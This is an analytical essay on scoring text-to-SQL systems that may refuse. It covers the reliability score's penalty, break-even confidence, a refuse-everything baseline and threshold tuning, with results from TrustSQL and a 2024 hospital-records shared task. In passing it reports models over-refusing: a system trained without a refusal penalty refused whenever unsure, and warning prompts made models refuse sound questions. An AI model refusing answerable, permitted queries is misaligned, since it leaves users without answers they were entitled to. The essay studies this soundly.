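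| Model | SQL tasks | Refusal and clarification tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR-SQL | 89.9% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 34.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.2% | 2.6% | 29.9% |

BAR-SQL is Tian and colleagues' own system, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 20,000 examples made by the same process as the test questions, then improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards for its responses. Its lead shows that targeted training can teach a small model one company's rules. The lead is weaker evidence of how the models would compare on an unfamiliar database, because the other models had no such training.

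The overall score doesn't show how a model failed, because a needless refusal and a wrong sales figure both score zero. At a penalty of 10, BAR-SQL's average would correspond to about 6% if every failure were a wrong query and 91% if every failure were a harmless refusal. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the possible range runs from −472% to 48%.

The training reward for BAR-SQL likewise does not penalize a wrong query. When a question calls for SQL, a wrong query can get partial credit if its structure or result resembles the reference, while a refusal gets no credit for accuracy. Partial credit helps a model learn to write complicated queries, but it also favors a near miss over a refusal. The reliability score penalizes a near miss as much as any other wrong query.

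An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a penalty can report the outcomes separately. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) cites TrustSQL's penalty but gives separate figures for correct answers, refusals and wrong queries that ran. Readers can then apply their own penalty, although they have to rank the systems themselves.

### Another measure called the reliability score

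Hongshen Xu and colleagues proposed a different "reliability score" in 2024 for general question answering, and several later papers use it. It is this measure, and not RS(c), that An and Xu criticise for rewarding mistakes. Its formula is

answering rate × truthfulness + (1 − answering rate) × accuracy

Truthfulness is the share of questions on which the system gives no false answer, so refusals count as truthful. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly.

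Because its weights change, this measure ranks a system that guesses on half the questions above one that refuses everything when a test has only unanswerable questions. Refusing everything puts all the weight on accuracy, which is 0 because no correct answers exist, while guessing moves some of the weight to truthfulness. With RS(c), the system that refuses everything scores 100% on this test at any penalty. The system that guesses on half the questions scores 50% without a penalty, 0% at a penalty of 1 and −450% at a penalty of 10.

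The two measures can also rank systems differently on an ordinary test. On the hospital questions, the measure from Xu and colleagues gives T5 63.4% and the cautious pipeline 16.3%, whereas RS(10) gives T5 36.6% and the pipeline 46.7%. A paper that reports a "reliability score" should therefore give the formula and, for RS(c), the penalty.

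## Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer

The penalty affects which system ranks first and determines how sure a system must be before it should answer. At a penalty of 1, a query is worth returning if it is more likely to be right than wrong. At a penalty of 10, it needs about a 91% chance of being right. An evaluator who uses 10 because earlier papers did has therefore chosen that 91% threshold on the users' behalf, perhaps without realising it.

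### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a system has written a query and has to decide whether to return it. Let p be the chance that the query is correct and e the chance that the question is unanswerable. Returning the query earns 1 point with probability p and loses c points otherwise, so its average value is

p − c(1 − p)

Refusing earns 1 point if the question is unanswerable and nothing if it is answerable, so its average value is e. The system should return the query when the first value is at least as large as the second, which gives

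p ≥ (c + e)/(1 + c)

Suppose a query has an 85% chance of being correct and its question has a 5% chance of being unanswerable. At a penalty of 4, returning the query has an expected score of 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 points and refusing has an expected score of 0.05, so the system should answer. At a penalty of 9, the expected score for returning the query falls to −0.5 points, so the system should refuse.

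| Penalty | Lowest p worth answering, e near 0 | Lowest p worth answering, e = 5% | Highest e at which answering can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% | 17% |
| 9 | 90% | 90.5% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 91.4% | 8% |

The last column applies to a system that is certain its SQL is right if the question is answerable. Even then, p can't exceed 1 − e, so refusing has the higher expected score once e is above 1/(c + 2). At a penalty of 10, a system should refuse any question that has more than about an 8% chance of being unanswerable, however good its SQL is.

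The rule is much older than text-to-SQL. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to Chow's work in 1957. Chow's rule sets the loss for rejecting as a fraction of the loss for an error. If that fraction is 0.2, the system should answer only when its best guess has more than an 80% chance of being right. A penalty of 4 gives the same threshold. On an answerable question, a refusal scores 1 point less than a correct query and a wrong query scores 5 points less, so refusing loses a fifth as many points as an error. Chow's rule has no counterpart to e, because it gives no extra credit for rejecting an input that has no right answer.

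*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which never happens in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) partly answers the first point. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%. Rough estimates of p are therefore often good enough at a low penalty. They are more of a problem at a penalty of 10, because 88% and 96% then fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

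### Stating the penalty in the question

A system can't follow the rule if it doesn't know the penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding a confidence target, t, to each test question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the break-even rule in reverse, with e left out. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (The paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

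Kalai and colleagues mention examinations that deducted marks for wrong answers and said so in the instructions, including India's entrance examinations for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. If a benchmark doesn't disclose its penalty, a model that answers more often may score best at one value and a model that abstains more often at another. Stating the penalty in the question lets a single model adapt to each value, so it may score best at all of them.

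Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, since harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary or even random targets as long as the question states them. This is reasonable for a general benchmark whose results thousands of unrelated users will read. But a hospital choosing a system for its own staff knows the application and the users, and can ask them.

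A model also may not follow a stated target. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing accuracy and error rates across several targets. PremiseSQL's experiment with 16 models gives some reason for doubt, since stronger warnings in the prompt made the models refuse many sound questions along with the flawed ones. A developer with a usable confidence score can avoid the problem by setting the refusal threshold outside the model.

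### Where two systems change places

Each system's score falls in a straight line as the penalty rises, so two systems change places at most once. The crossover is the difference in their correct outcomes divided by the difference in their errors. On TrustSQL's hospital questions, T5 had 1,594 correct outcomes and 91 errors, and the cautious pipeline had 1,072 and 20. They tie at

c = (1,594 − 1,072)/(91 − 20) = 522/71 ≈ 7.4

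T5 produced about 7.4 more correct outcomes than the pipeline for each additional error. It is the better choice for anyone who would accept one more error to get that many more correct outcomes; otherwise, the pipeline is better. At the penalty where the two systems tie, both score 49.5%.

The crossover also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. T5's advantage comes entirely from the answerable questions, which make up half of this test. If both systems kept their error rates on each group of questions, changing the share of unanswerable questions would move the crossover as follows.

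| Unanswerable questions | Penalty at which the pipeline overtakes T5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 10% | 24 |
| None | 32 |

A hospital that sets the penalty at 10 should therefore prefer the pipeline if half of its staff's questions are unanswerable, and T5 if only a fifth are. The choice of system can depend as much on the share of unanswerable questions as on the penalty.

### The 2024 shared task on hospital records

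The 2024 shared task on hospital records was the largest public competition to use the reliability score. Lee and colleagues ranked the teams using a penalty of 10. The test had 1,167 questions about a public sample of 100 patients' records, and 233 of the questions (20%) were unanswerable. More than 100 people applied, and eight teams completed the task, which included submitting their code for checking.

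The published results give only the scores, but the error counts can be calculated from them. When the penalty equals the number of questions, each error lowers the score by 100 percentage points, so the number of errors is (RS(0) − RS(N))/100. For the winner, this is (88.17 + 711.83)/100 = 8. RS(0) gives the number of correct outcomes, and the remaining questions are missed answers.

| Place and team | RS(0) | RS(10) | RS(N) | Correct outcomes | Errors | Missed answers |
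|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2% | 81.3% | −712% | 1,029 | 8 | 130 |
| 2. PromptMind | 82.6% | 74.9% | −817% | 964 | 9 | 194 |
| 3. ProbGate | 81.9% | 74.2% | −818% | 956 | 9 | 202 |
| 4. KU-DMIS | 72.1% | 59.2% | −1,428% | 841 | 15 | 311 |
| 5. AIRI NLP | 68.9% | 44.0% | −2,831% | 804 | 29 | 334 |
| 6. LTRC-IIITH | 66.8% | 43.7% | −2,633% | 780 | 27 | 360 |
| 7. Saama Technologies | 53.2% | 36.1% | −1,947% | 621 | 20 | 526 |
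| 8. Project PRIMUS | 14.1% | −713.4% | about −84,900% | 165 | 849 | 153 |

Setting the penalty at 10 hardly affected the ranking. The first four teams would have kept their places at any penalty, because each had more correct outcomes than every team below it and no more errors. Project PRIMUS would always have come last. Only places five to seven depend on the penalty. LTRC-IIITH ties with AIRI NLP at a penalty of 12. Saama Technologies, which made fewer errors than either but missed far more answers, overtakes AIRI NLP at about 20 and LTRC-IIITH at about 23. By then all three score less than the 20% that a system would get for refusing everything.

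The top four teams all fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning that they trained it further on the task's own examples, but they decided when to refuse in different ways:

- LG AI Research & KAIST had the model label unanswerable questions itself and then trained it on those labels.
- PromptMind returned a query only if three models (versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude Opus) agreed.
- ProbGate refused when the probabilities of the query's tokens were too low. It chose the threshold from the share of unanswerable questions in the validation set.
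- KU-DMIS sampled several queries and refused if they were inconsistent.

The next three teams used pipelines of smaller specialised models, usually with a screen for unanswerable questions, a SQL generator and a final check. Lee and colleagues note that the single-model approach tended to do better, but that nobody had fully explored pipelines built from large models. They add that fine-tuning on guessed labels at test time works well on a fixed benchmark but may not suit a live system, so the best scores may be somewhat optimistic.

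Project PRIMUS was the only team that did no fine-tuning. It prompted SQLCoder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with some examples and relied on it to return null when it should refuse. LTRC-IIITH started from the same model but fine-tuned one copy to detect unanswerable questions and another to write SQL, then discarded queries that had low probabilities or failed to run. LTRC-IIITH made 27 errors, compared with 849 for Project PRIMUS.

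### Why the penalty shouldn't depend on the size of the test

No team had a positive RS(N), and Lee and colleagues conclude that the systems were still far from completely reliable. But a single error makes RS(N) negative, so a positive score shows only that a system made no mistakes on that particular test, which is harder on a longer test. The winner gave false answers to 0.69% of the questions. At that rate, it would have about an even chance of making no errors on a test with only 100 questions, and if it made none, its score would be close to 88%.

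At a constant error rate, RS(N) also falls as the test gets longer, so a comparison across tests can rank a system below one that makes errors more often. KU-DMIS made errors on 1.29% of the shared task's questions and had an RS(N) of −1,428%. The cautious pipeline made errors on only 1.07% of TrustSQL's hospital questions, but its RS(N) was lower, at −1,943%, because that test was 60% longer.

Setting the penalty c equal to the number of questions N is a mistake, because a false lab value does the same damage however many questions are in the test. With c = N, the shared task required 99.91% confidence before answering, and adding questions would have raised that threshold even though nothing about the hospital had changed. An evaluator who wants a very strict setting can use a fixed penalty such as 100, which corresponds to 99% confidence, or report the number of errors and the number of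 questions.

### One penalty for two kinds of error

The reliability score gives wrong queries and unsupported queries the same penalty. This is a reasonable default, but either kind of error could deserve the larger penalty. A made-up seating capacity may go uncorrected for longer than a wrong average attendance, because the database doesn't contain the right capacity, while the right attendance may later appear in another report. On the other hand, a wrong query concerns data the organisation does record, which may be the data its staff rely on most.

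The choice can change the ranking. The table recalculates the two hospital systems' scores with separate penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong query | Penalty for an unsupported query | Pipeline | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 46.7% | 36.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 49.9% | 54.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 48.8% | 43.6% |

T5 moves ahead if unsupported queries count half as much, since they account for 65 of its 91 errors. An evaluator with no firm view on which error is worse can keep a single penalty but should publish W and U separately so that readers can apply their own penalties.

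The subject of a question probably matters more than the kind of error. A wrong drug dose is much more dangerous than a wrong count of last year's visitors, but the standard score treats them alike. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal also doesn't distinguish large errors from small ones. A hospital that can separate its questions by risk can set a penalty for each group and score the groups separately.

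### No cost for a missed answer

If delay does harm, the evaluator can deduct m points for each missed answer instead of scoring it as zero. For a question that is almost certainly answerable, the system should then answer when p is at least (c − m)/(1 + c). At a penalty of 10, deducting 1 point lowers the required confidence from 91% to 82%. In the shared task, the same deduction would raise the penalty at which Saama Technologies overtakes AIRI NLP from about 20 to about 42.

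In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested the effect of reducing or removing the penalty for needless refusals during training. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what information was missing. The questions covered mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, not SQL. On answerable questions, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for saying "I don't know". Liang and colleagues then repeated the training with a smaller deduction and with none.

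| Deduction for a needless refusal | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Answerable: the rest | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 36.2% | 17.7% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 20.1% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 68.1% |

Without the deduction, refusals and wrong answers received the same reward on answerable questions, while refusals on unanswerable questions were still rewarded. This encouraged the model to refuse whenever it was unsure. It refused more unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 11 points lower than with the full deduction. The extra refusals also didn't make its answers more reliable, since it was right on 72% of the answerable questions it answered with or without the deduction.

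The model trained without a deduction would still get a higher reliability score than the one trained with the full deduction. This would hold at any penalty if half of the questions were unanswerable, and at any penalty above about 1.5 if one in ten were. The reason is the break-even rule. At a penalty of 10, an answer with a 72% chance of being right loses about 2 points on average, so even refusing at random would raise the score. If the penalty reflects the harm of a wrong answer, a model whose answers are right 72% of the time should hardly answer at all. But if users would be unhappy with a system that refuses a third of the answerable questions, the penalty is too high or the score needs a deduction for missed answers.

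### When users can't check the query

The strongest reason for a high penalty is that the user has no way to spot an error. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, makes this case from experience leading a system for sales staff at Apple from 2021 to 2024. The staff couldn't read SQL and never saw the queries. Wu argues that a system that is right 85% of the time is unusable in this setting, because nobody knows which 15% of the answers are wrong. Software agents that read a figure and act on it have the same problem and are even less likely to notice an error.

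Wu's system refused many requests so that it would make fewer hidden errors. It matched each request to one of a few thousand prewritten question templates, asked the user to confirm the question, and only then ran a fixed query. If no template fitted, it suggested questions it could answer. This prevents invented queries, but errors can still occur if a template contains a mistake or a user confirms the wrong question.

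Wu gives three conditions under which the exchange is worthwhile:

- Users treat the output as fact and can't or won't inspect the query.
- The same kinds of question keep coming up.
- An error costs much more than a refusal.

The first and third directly affect the penalty, while the second determines whether a fixed set of templates can cover enough questions. None of the three holds for an analyst who is investigating an anomaly in data she knows well, reads SQL fluently and checks every query. She can use a flawed query as a draft, whereas a refusal holds her up, so a low penalty makes more sense for her.

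The evidence for this argument is thin. Wu reports no accuracy figures and acknowledges that nobody has tested the central claim, which would mean counting how often users notice errors in each type of system. Apple's system also later switched to an agent that writes its own queries. Wu notes that the database still did the arithmetic and the agent recorded its steps, but lists "fluent wrong answer" as the agent's failure mode. Apple evidently accepted some risk of hidden errors to answer more questions.

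Showing users the SQL isn't enough to justify a low penalty. In the study by Ipeirotis and Zheng, SQL users could see and edit the generated queries but still missed many errors. An evaluator should find out how often users catch errors before assuming that they will.

### Asking users for the penalty

Most users couldn't say what c should be, but they can compare concrete outcomes. The following procedure uses such comparisons to find a usable range for c. It should take place before anyone sees the test results, because a developer who knows the crossovers can choose a penalty that favours a particular system.

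1. Collect typical questions and group them by how the answers will be used. For each group, write down what happens if the system refuses and what happens if it gives a false answer that nobody notices. Involve the people who bear the consequences as well as those who ask the questions.

2. Offer a trade. "The system now refuses these 11 questions. A new version would answer ten of them correctly and one wrongly, and you wouldn't know which. Do you want it?" If the person says yes, reduce the number of correct answers, and if they say no, increase it. The number of correct answers at which they can't decide is the penalty. Someone who hesitates at nine correct answers for one wrong answer has a penalty of 9.

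3. Compare the result with an estimate of costs. Suppose a correct answer saves a concert promoter's staff 10 minutes, an unnoticed error costs them three hours and an error they notice costs 10 minutes. If they notice 40% of errors, the average error costs 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 10 = 112 minutes, which gives a penalty of about 11. To estimate the share they notice, the evaluator can plant known errors in a trial and count how many the staff report.

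4. Keep the range of answers for each group of questions. An average of 2 and 50 may describe nobody's needs.

5. After the test, compare each range with the crossovers. For the two hospital systems, a range of 2 to 5 favours T5 and a range of 10 to 20 favours the pipeline, so nobody needs to settle on an exact value. If the range includes 7.4, the evaluator should report the scores at both ends and say that the choice depends on the penalty.

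It is better to ask users how many correct queries would offset one wrong answer than to ask them for a minimum confidence. They might find it hard to choose between 90%, 95% and 99%, but these correspond to penalties of 9, 19 and 99 correct queries per wrong answer.

The trade in step 2 already reflects how much users dislike refusals, since someone who hates waiting will accept worse odds. An evaluator who also deducts m points for a missed answer would count that dislike twice. If the person considers k correct answers for one wrong answer an even trade, the penalty for a wrong answer has to rise to k + m(k + 1) to represent the same preference. With k = 9 and m = 0.5, the penalty is 14.

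A benchmark for the general public has no single group of users to ask, so the evaluator can report how the results change with the penalty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, describes a similar approach that studies performance at different penalties for declining. Penalties of 1, 4 and 9 for a wrong answer cover required confidences from 50% to 90%. Each system should be able to adjust when it refuses for each penalty, since a threshold chosen for a penalty of 1 will usually let through too many errors at 9.

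## Comparing with a system that refuses everything

A program that refuses every question needs neither a language model nor a database. Under the reliability score, it earns one point for each unanswerable question and nothing for each answerable one. Because it never gives a wrong answer, its score is the same at every penalty and equals u, the share of unanswerable questions in the test. In TrustSQL, u is 50%.

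In the 2024 shared task on hospital records, a system that refuses every question scores 20% (233 of 1,167 questions). Lee and colleagues listed this baseline among the shared task's results and called 20% "not a trivial score", since even a few errors can lower a real system's score below that when the penalty is high. One of the eight teams, Project PRIMUS, scored 14.1% even with no penalty.

### The gain over refusing everything

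The refuse-everything baseline earns R + U points. It refuses the R questions that the real system also refused correctly, and the U questions for which the real system wrote an unsupported query. Subtracting these points gives the real system's gain over the baseline:

gain = (A + R − cW − cU)/N − (R + U)/N = (A − cW − (1 + c)U)/N

| Outcome | Real system | Refusing everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
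| Correct query (A) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Missed answer (M) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong query (W) | −c | 0 | −c |
| Unsupported query (U) | −c | +1 | −(c + 1) |
| Correct refusal (R) | +1 | +1 | 0 |

An unsupported query lowers a system's score relative to the baseline by c + 1 points, because the system incurs the penalty c and loses the point for refusing. The baseline earns every point available for correct refusals, so only correct queries can raise a system above it. Of the cautious pipeline's 1,072 correct outcomes on the hospital questions, 922 are refusals that the baseline makes too. At a penalty of 10, the pipeline's gain over the baseline is (150 − 80 − 132)/1,868 = −3.3%, and T5 with a threshold has a gain of (725 − 260 − 715)/1,868 = −13.4%.

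These two systems are typical. Of the 56 results that Lee and colleagues report in TrustSQL, 54 are above 50% with no penalty. At a penalty of 10, only two are:

- The pipeline with a filter, GPT-3.5 and a final check scored 51.4% on the flight questions. Two more errors would have put it below 50%.
- The T5 variant that wrote a single query scored 50.1% on Spider.

So few succeeded because query precision was usually too low. For the gain to be positive, A must exceed cW + (1 + c)U, which is possible only if precision is above c/(1 + c), or 90.9% at a penalty of 10. If every error is an unsupported query, the minimum rises to 91.7%. The two successful systems had precisions of 93.5% and 100%. None of the other 54 results reached 90%.

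### The penalty at which refusing everything wins

Setting the gain to zero gives the highest penalty at which a system still matches the baseline:

c = (A − U)/(W + U)

The pipeline ties with refusing everything at a penalty of 6.9, and T5 does at 7.3. The pipeline overtakes T5 only at a penalty of about 7.4, when both already score below 50%, so the pipeline is never the best of the three options on this test. T5 is best at penalties up to 7.3, and refusing everything is best above that.

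The strongest systems in the shared task did much better. The winner scores above the baseline up to a penalty of about 99, the second- and third-place teams up to about 80, and the teams in places five to seven up to around 20. The baseline was easier to beat here because only a fifth of the questions were unanswerable, but the winner also made just eight errors.

Refusing everything scores u only if a missed answer scores zero. If each missed answer loses m points, the score is u − m(1 − u). With m = 0.5 and a penalty of 10, refusing everything scores 25% on TrustSQL's hospital questions, below both the pipeline (25.9%) and T5 (31.7%). An evaluator who finds it absurd that refusing everything beats T5 when missed answers score zero may really be objecting to how missed answers are scored.

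### Does a score above zero make a system deployable?

Lee and colleagues write in TrustSQL that a system scoring above zero is reliable enough to deploy, because its benefit exceeds its harm at the chosen penalty. They accept that the refuse-everything baseline passes this test and that it defeats the purpose of ordinary text-to-SQL, but argue that it handles half of TrustSQL's questions correctly with no risk. It may therefore be more reliable than a system that always writes a query and does more harm than good.

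That comparison is fair, but it shows only that some systems are worse than having no system. Refusing everything has the same effect on users as having no system, yet it scores 50% on this test. A system that scores well above zero can therefore still leave its users worse off. At a penalty of 10, 18 of the 20 results above zero are below that 50% baseline.

Whether a system passes also depends on how many unanswerable questions the evaluator includes. Ten of the 20 results above zero come from systems that score below zero on the answerable questions alone. For example, one version of T5 scores 6.0% on the full set of flight questions but −41.8% on the answerable half. It passes only because it refuses most of the unanswerable questions.

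A positive gain is a better minimum requirement, although it can undervalue a system whose refusals are informative. T5's refusal precision on the hospital records is 83%, so a refusal gives the user good reason to stop searching the database. A system that refuses every question earns the same point for each correct refusal, but its refusals give the user no such reason. This concern hardly applies to the pipeline, whose refusal precision is only 54%.

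A positive gain isn't sufficient either, since the T5 variant with one query also achieves a positive gain. Lee and colleagues cite that system as an example of how easily extreme caution lifts a score above zero, and they note that getting past 50% with cautious systems needs more work. Before deployment, an evaluator should require both a positive gain at the users' own penalty and a minimum share of answerable questions answered correctly.

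### Adjusting for the expected share of unanswerable questions

Half of TrustSQL's questions are unanswerable because its designers chose that balance, and few workplaces will match it. The evaluator can correct for this by scoring the two groups separately and weighting them by the shares expected in use:

expected score = (1 − u) × score on answerable questions + u × score on unanswerable questions

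If a fifth of the hospital questions were unanswerable, the pipeline's expected score at a penalty of 10 would be 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 85.9 = 23.2%, and T5's would be 0.8 × 49.8 + 0.2 × 23.4 = 44.5%.

| Unanswerable questions (u) | Refusing everything | Pipeline | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 49.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 15.3% | 47.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 23.2% | 44.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 31.0% | 41.9% |
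| 40% | 40% | 38.8% | 39.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.7% | 36.6% |

The pipeline overtakes T5 when about 40% of the questions are unanswerable. By then, a system that refuses everything already scores higher than both, having passed the pipeline at 35% and T5 at 39%. So at this penalty, too, the pipeline is never the best choice.

Reweighting assumes that each system would behave the same way within each group. This is reasonable if the system handles every question separately and its prompt and refusal threshold stay fixed, but not if the developer adjusts the system to the expected share of unanswerable questions. In EHRSQL, Lee and colleagues knew that a third of the validation questions were unanswerable, so they set one refusal threshold to make the model refuse the least certain third. A developer who expected 5% would choose a different threshold and get different scores in both groups. Changing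 the prompt can also shift behaviour in both groups, as it did in PremiseSQL. After any such change, the evaluator has to run the test again.

The assumption also fails if the unanswerable questions that users ask are harder or easier to recognise than those in the test. An evaluator who knows which kinds are common can score each kind separately and weight the scores in the same way.

The same method can roughly compare recent models with the baseline. The next table shows the highest penalty at which the average model still matches refusing everything, based on the averages that Lin and colleagues report for 16 models. Flawed questions count as unanswerable, and a partial refusal counts as half a query.

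| Prompt | 10% flawed | 30% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only asks for SQL | 1.7 | 0.6 | Below the baseline at any penalty |
| Warns of possible errors | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Asserts that there is a flaw | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

With a penalty of 10, refusing everything would beat the average model under all three prompts, even if no question were flawed. This is mainly because only 72% to 76% of the models' queries for sound questions were correct. Some of those failures probably come from faults in the reference queries, and the models had no confidence threshold to filter out doubtful answers. But the estimate suggests that a recent model with a plain prompt isn't suitable where errors do serious harm.

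### How many real questions have no answer

There is little evidence on what share of questions in real use are unanswerable. *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to dataset builders often leaving such questions out, because handling them takes more than writing a reference query. The available figures come from quite different settings, and none was measured directly on a current system.

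The oldest figure, and among the most useful, comes from *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, 1992), which reports a test with 971 spontaneous spoken queries about air travel from 37 people working through set tasks. Only 687 queries were classed as answerable, and the organisers didn't score responses to the other 29%. On the answerable queries, they counted a false answer as twice as bad as no answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1. Refusing everything would have scored zero, and every system in the language-understanding test scored higher, partly because answering an unanswerable query carried no penalty.

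Data from a commercial product give a lower figure. In *Know What I don't Know*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) examined about 3,000 questions that had failed in a Microsoft text-to-SQL product. Nearly 20% were ambiguous or unanswerable. The unanswerable ones made up 45% of that group, or about 9% of all the failures. Some of these would count as answerable under the definition used here, such as a request for a country's balance of trade when the table lists its imports and exports. Without such calculations and questions about values that don't occur in the table, the figure is about 6%. The share among all the product's questions could be lower still, because the sample excludes successes. It could also be higher if users didn't notice plausible but false answers to some unanswerable questions.

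Surveys give higher figures but measure something slightly different. Of the 230 question templates that Lee and colleagues drew from their hospital poll for EHRSQL, 56 (24%) were unanswerable. But the share of templates doesn't measure how often people would ask such questions, and they added some answerable templates themselves. *KaggleDBQA* (2021) had 20 people, who didn't need to know SQL, write 400 questions, and set aside about a third. These included yes/no questions and percentages, which SQL can handle, so the unanswerable share must be smaller.

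The share of unanswerable questions can also change after launch. *Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems* (Fürst, Kosten and colleagues, 2024) describes a public system that logged 5,900 questions during the 2022 football World Cup. When users kept asking about players' clubs and coaches, the team added that information to the database, which made some unanswerable questions answerable. The paper doesn't report how many questions were unanswerable. The system produced no SQL for 625 questions (11%), but this figure doesn't measure the unanswerable share, because some of those were answerable questions in other languages and some unanswerable ones may have received a query.

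An evaluator with no data from their own users could therefore calculate scores for shares of unanswerable questions from 5% to 30%. At a penalty of 10, T5 beats both the pipeline and refusing everything throughout that range, so the exact share doesn't affect the choice. The pipeline leads T5 at TrustSQL's share of 50%, which is well outside the range. The range is only a guide, and a public system whose users know little about the database could get a larger share of unanswerable questions.

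If the best choice changes within the range, the evaluator needs a better estimate. The most direct way to get one is to label a random sample of a few hundred questions from the intended users. The sample should include questions the system appeared to answer successfully, because some of those answers may be unsupported queries that nobody noticed.

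## Setting the threshold for refusing

Many systems refuse when a query's confidence score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives users more correct queries (A), but also more wrong queries (W) and unsupported queries (U). The acceptable number of extra errors depends on the penalty, so a threshold that works well at one penalty can be worse than refusing everything at another.

### Matching the threshold to the penalty

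To choose a threshold, a developer runs the system on labeled questions and counts the outcomes at each possible threshold. The best threshold has the largest total gain over refusing every question, which is A − cW − (1 + c)U points. If no threshold has a positive gain, the system should refuse every question.

Suppose a system produces the following counts. Each row includes all queries that score at or above the threshold.

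| Threshold | A | W | U | A − W − U | Gain at a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 39 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 70 | 3 | 1 | 66 | 29 |
| 0.70 | 90 | 8 | 4 | 78 | −34 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 14 | 10 | 76 | −150 |

At a penalty of 10, 0.95 scores highest of these thresholds and 0.85 scores slightly lower. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.70 adds 50 correct queries but also 11 errors, so the system scores 34 points lower than if it refused every question.

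Lee and colleagues chose the thresholds for T5 in TrustSQL with a simpler rule. They sorted the queries from most to least confident, added 1 for each correct query, subtracted 1 for each incorrect one, and put the threshold where the running total peaked. This maximises A − W − U, so it would select 0.70 in the example.

The rule keeps lowering the threshold as long as the next queries are right more often than wrong, but at a penalty of 10, the system should answer only when it is about 91% confident. Ten queries, six right and four wrong, would add 2 to the running total but lower the score by 34 points at that penalty. On TrustSQL's hospital questions, T5 has an A − W − U of 634, yet it scores worse than refusing everything at a penalty of 10. The rule is inexact even at a penalty of 1, because an unsupported query then scores 2 points less than refusing.

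The tuning questions may have made the thresholds even more lenient. Lee and colleagues describe subtracting 1 for queries on unanswerable questions too, but they put all of TrustSQL's unanswerable questions in the test set and don't say which, if any, they used for tuning. A threshold tuned only on answerable questions doesn't reflect the penalty for queries on unanswerable questions, which made up most of T5's errors.

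The rule can also be unstable. On Spider, T5 was right on only 51% of the answerable questions when it had to answer them all. If right and wrong queries are about equally common and the confidence score barely separates them, the running total stays near zero and can peak almost anywhere. That may be why, with two similar scores based on distance from the training data, T5 answered a single question using one and 562 of the 1,054 questions using the other. It was right on 35% of those 562.

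### Tuning and testing on different questions

A threshold chosen on the test questions will look better than it is. When a developer compares many thresholds, one will score highest partly because a few errors happened to fall just below it. At a penalty of 10, excluding one wrong query that falls just below the threshold adds 10 points, even if the next similar query is just as likely to fall above it.

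If the confidence score comes from a trained model, the developer needs three separate groups of questions: one for training the model, one for setting the threshold and one for testing. Song and colleagues also kept each question template in a single group, so that the test didn't consist of rephrased training questions.

The tuning questions should resemble the questions users will ask, including the share that are unanswerable. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) tested versions of T5, Llama 3 and GPT-4 on new databases or unfamiliar query structures, and tuned the refusal rule on a sample of these unfamiliar questions. The rule removed about 80% of the errors on average, but users got only one or two correct queries for every five requests. On hospital questions closer to the training data, the rule withheld far fewer correct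 queries. With some models, only about 10% of the queries it withheld were correct.

### Where confidence scores come from

The scores that need the least computation use the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a query, but not every provider makes these available. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) adapts such scores to SQL. Its method ignores tokens that don't affect the result, such as extra spaces, and adds the probabilities of equivalent choices, such as `select` and `SELECT`.

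Another approach is to sample several queries and measure how many agree. This multiplies the computation needed for each question, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

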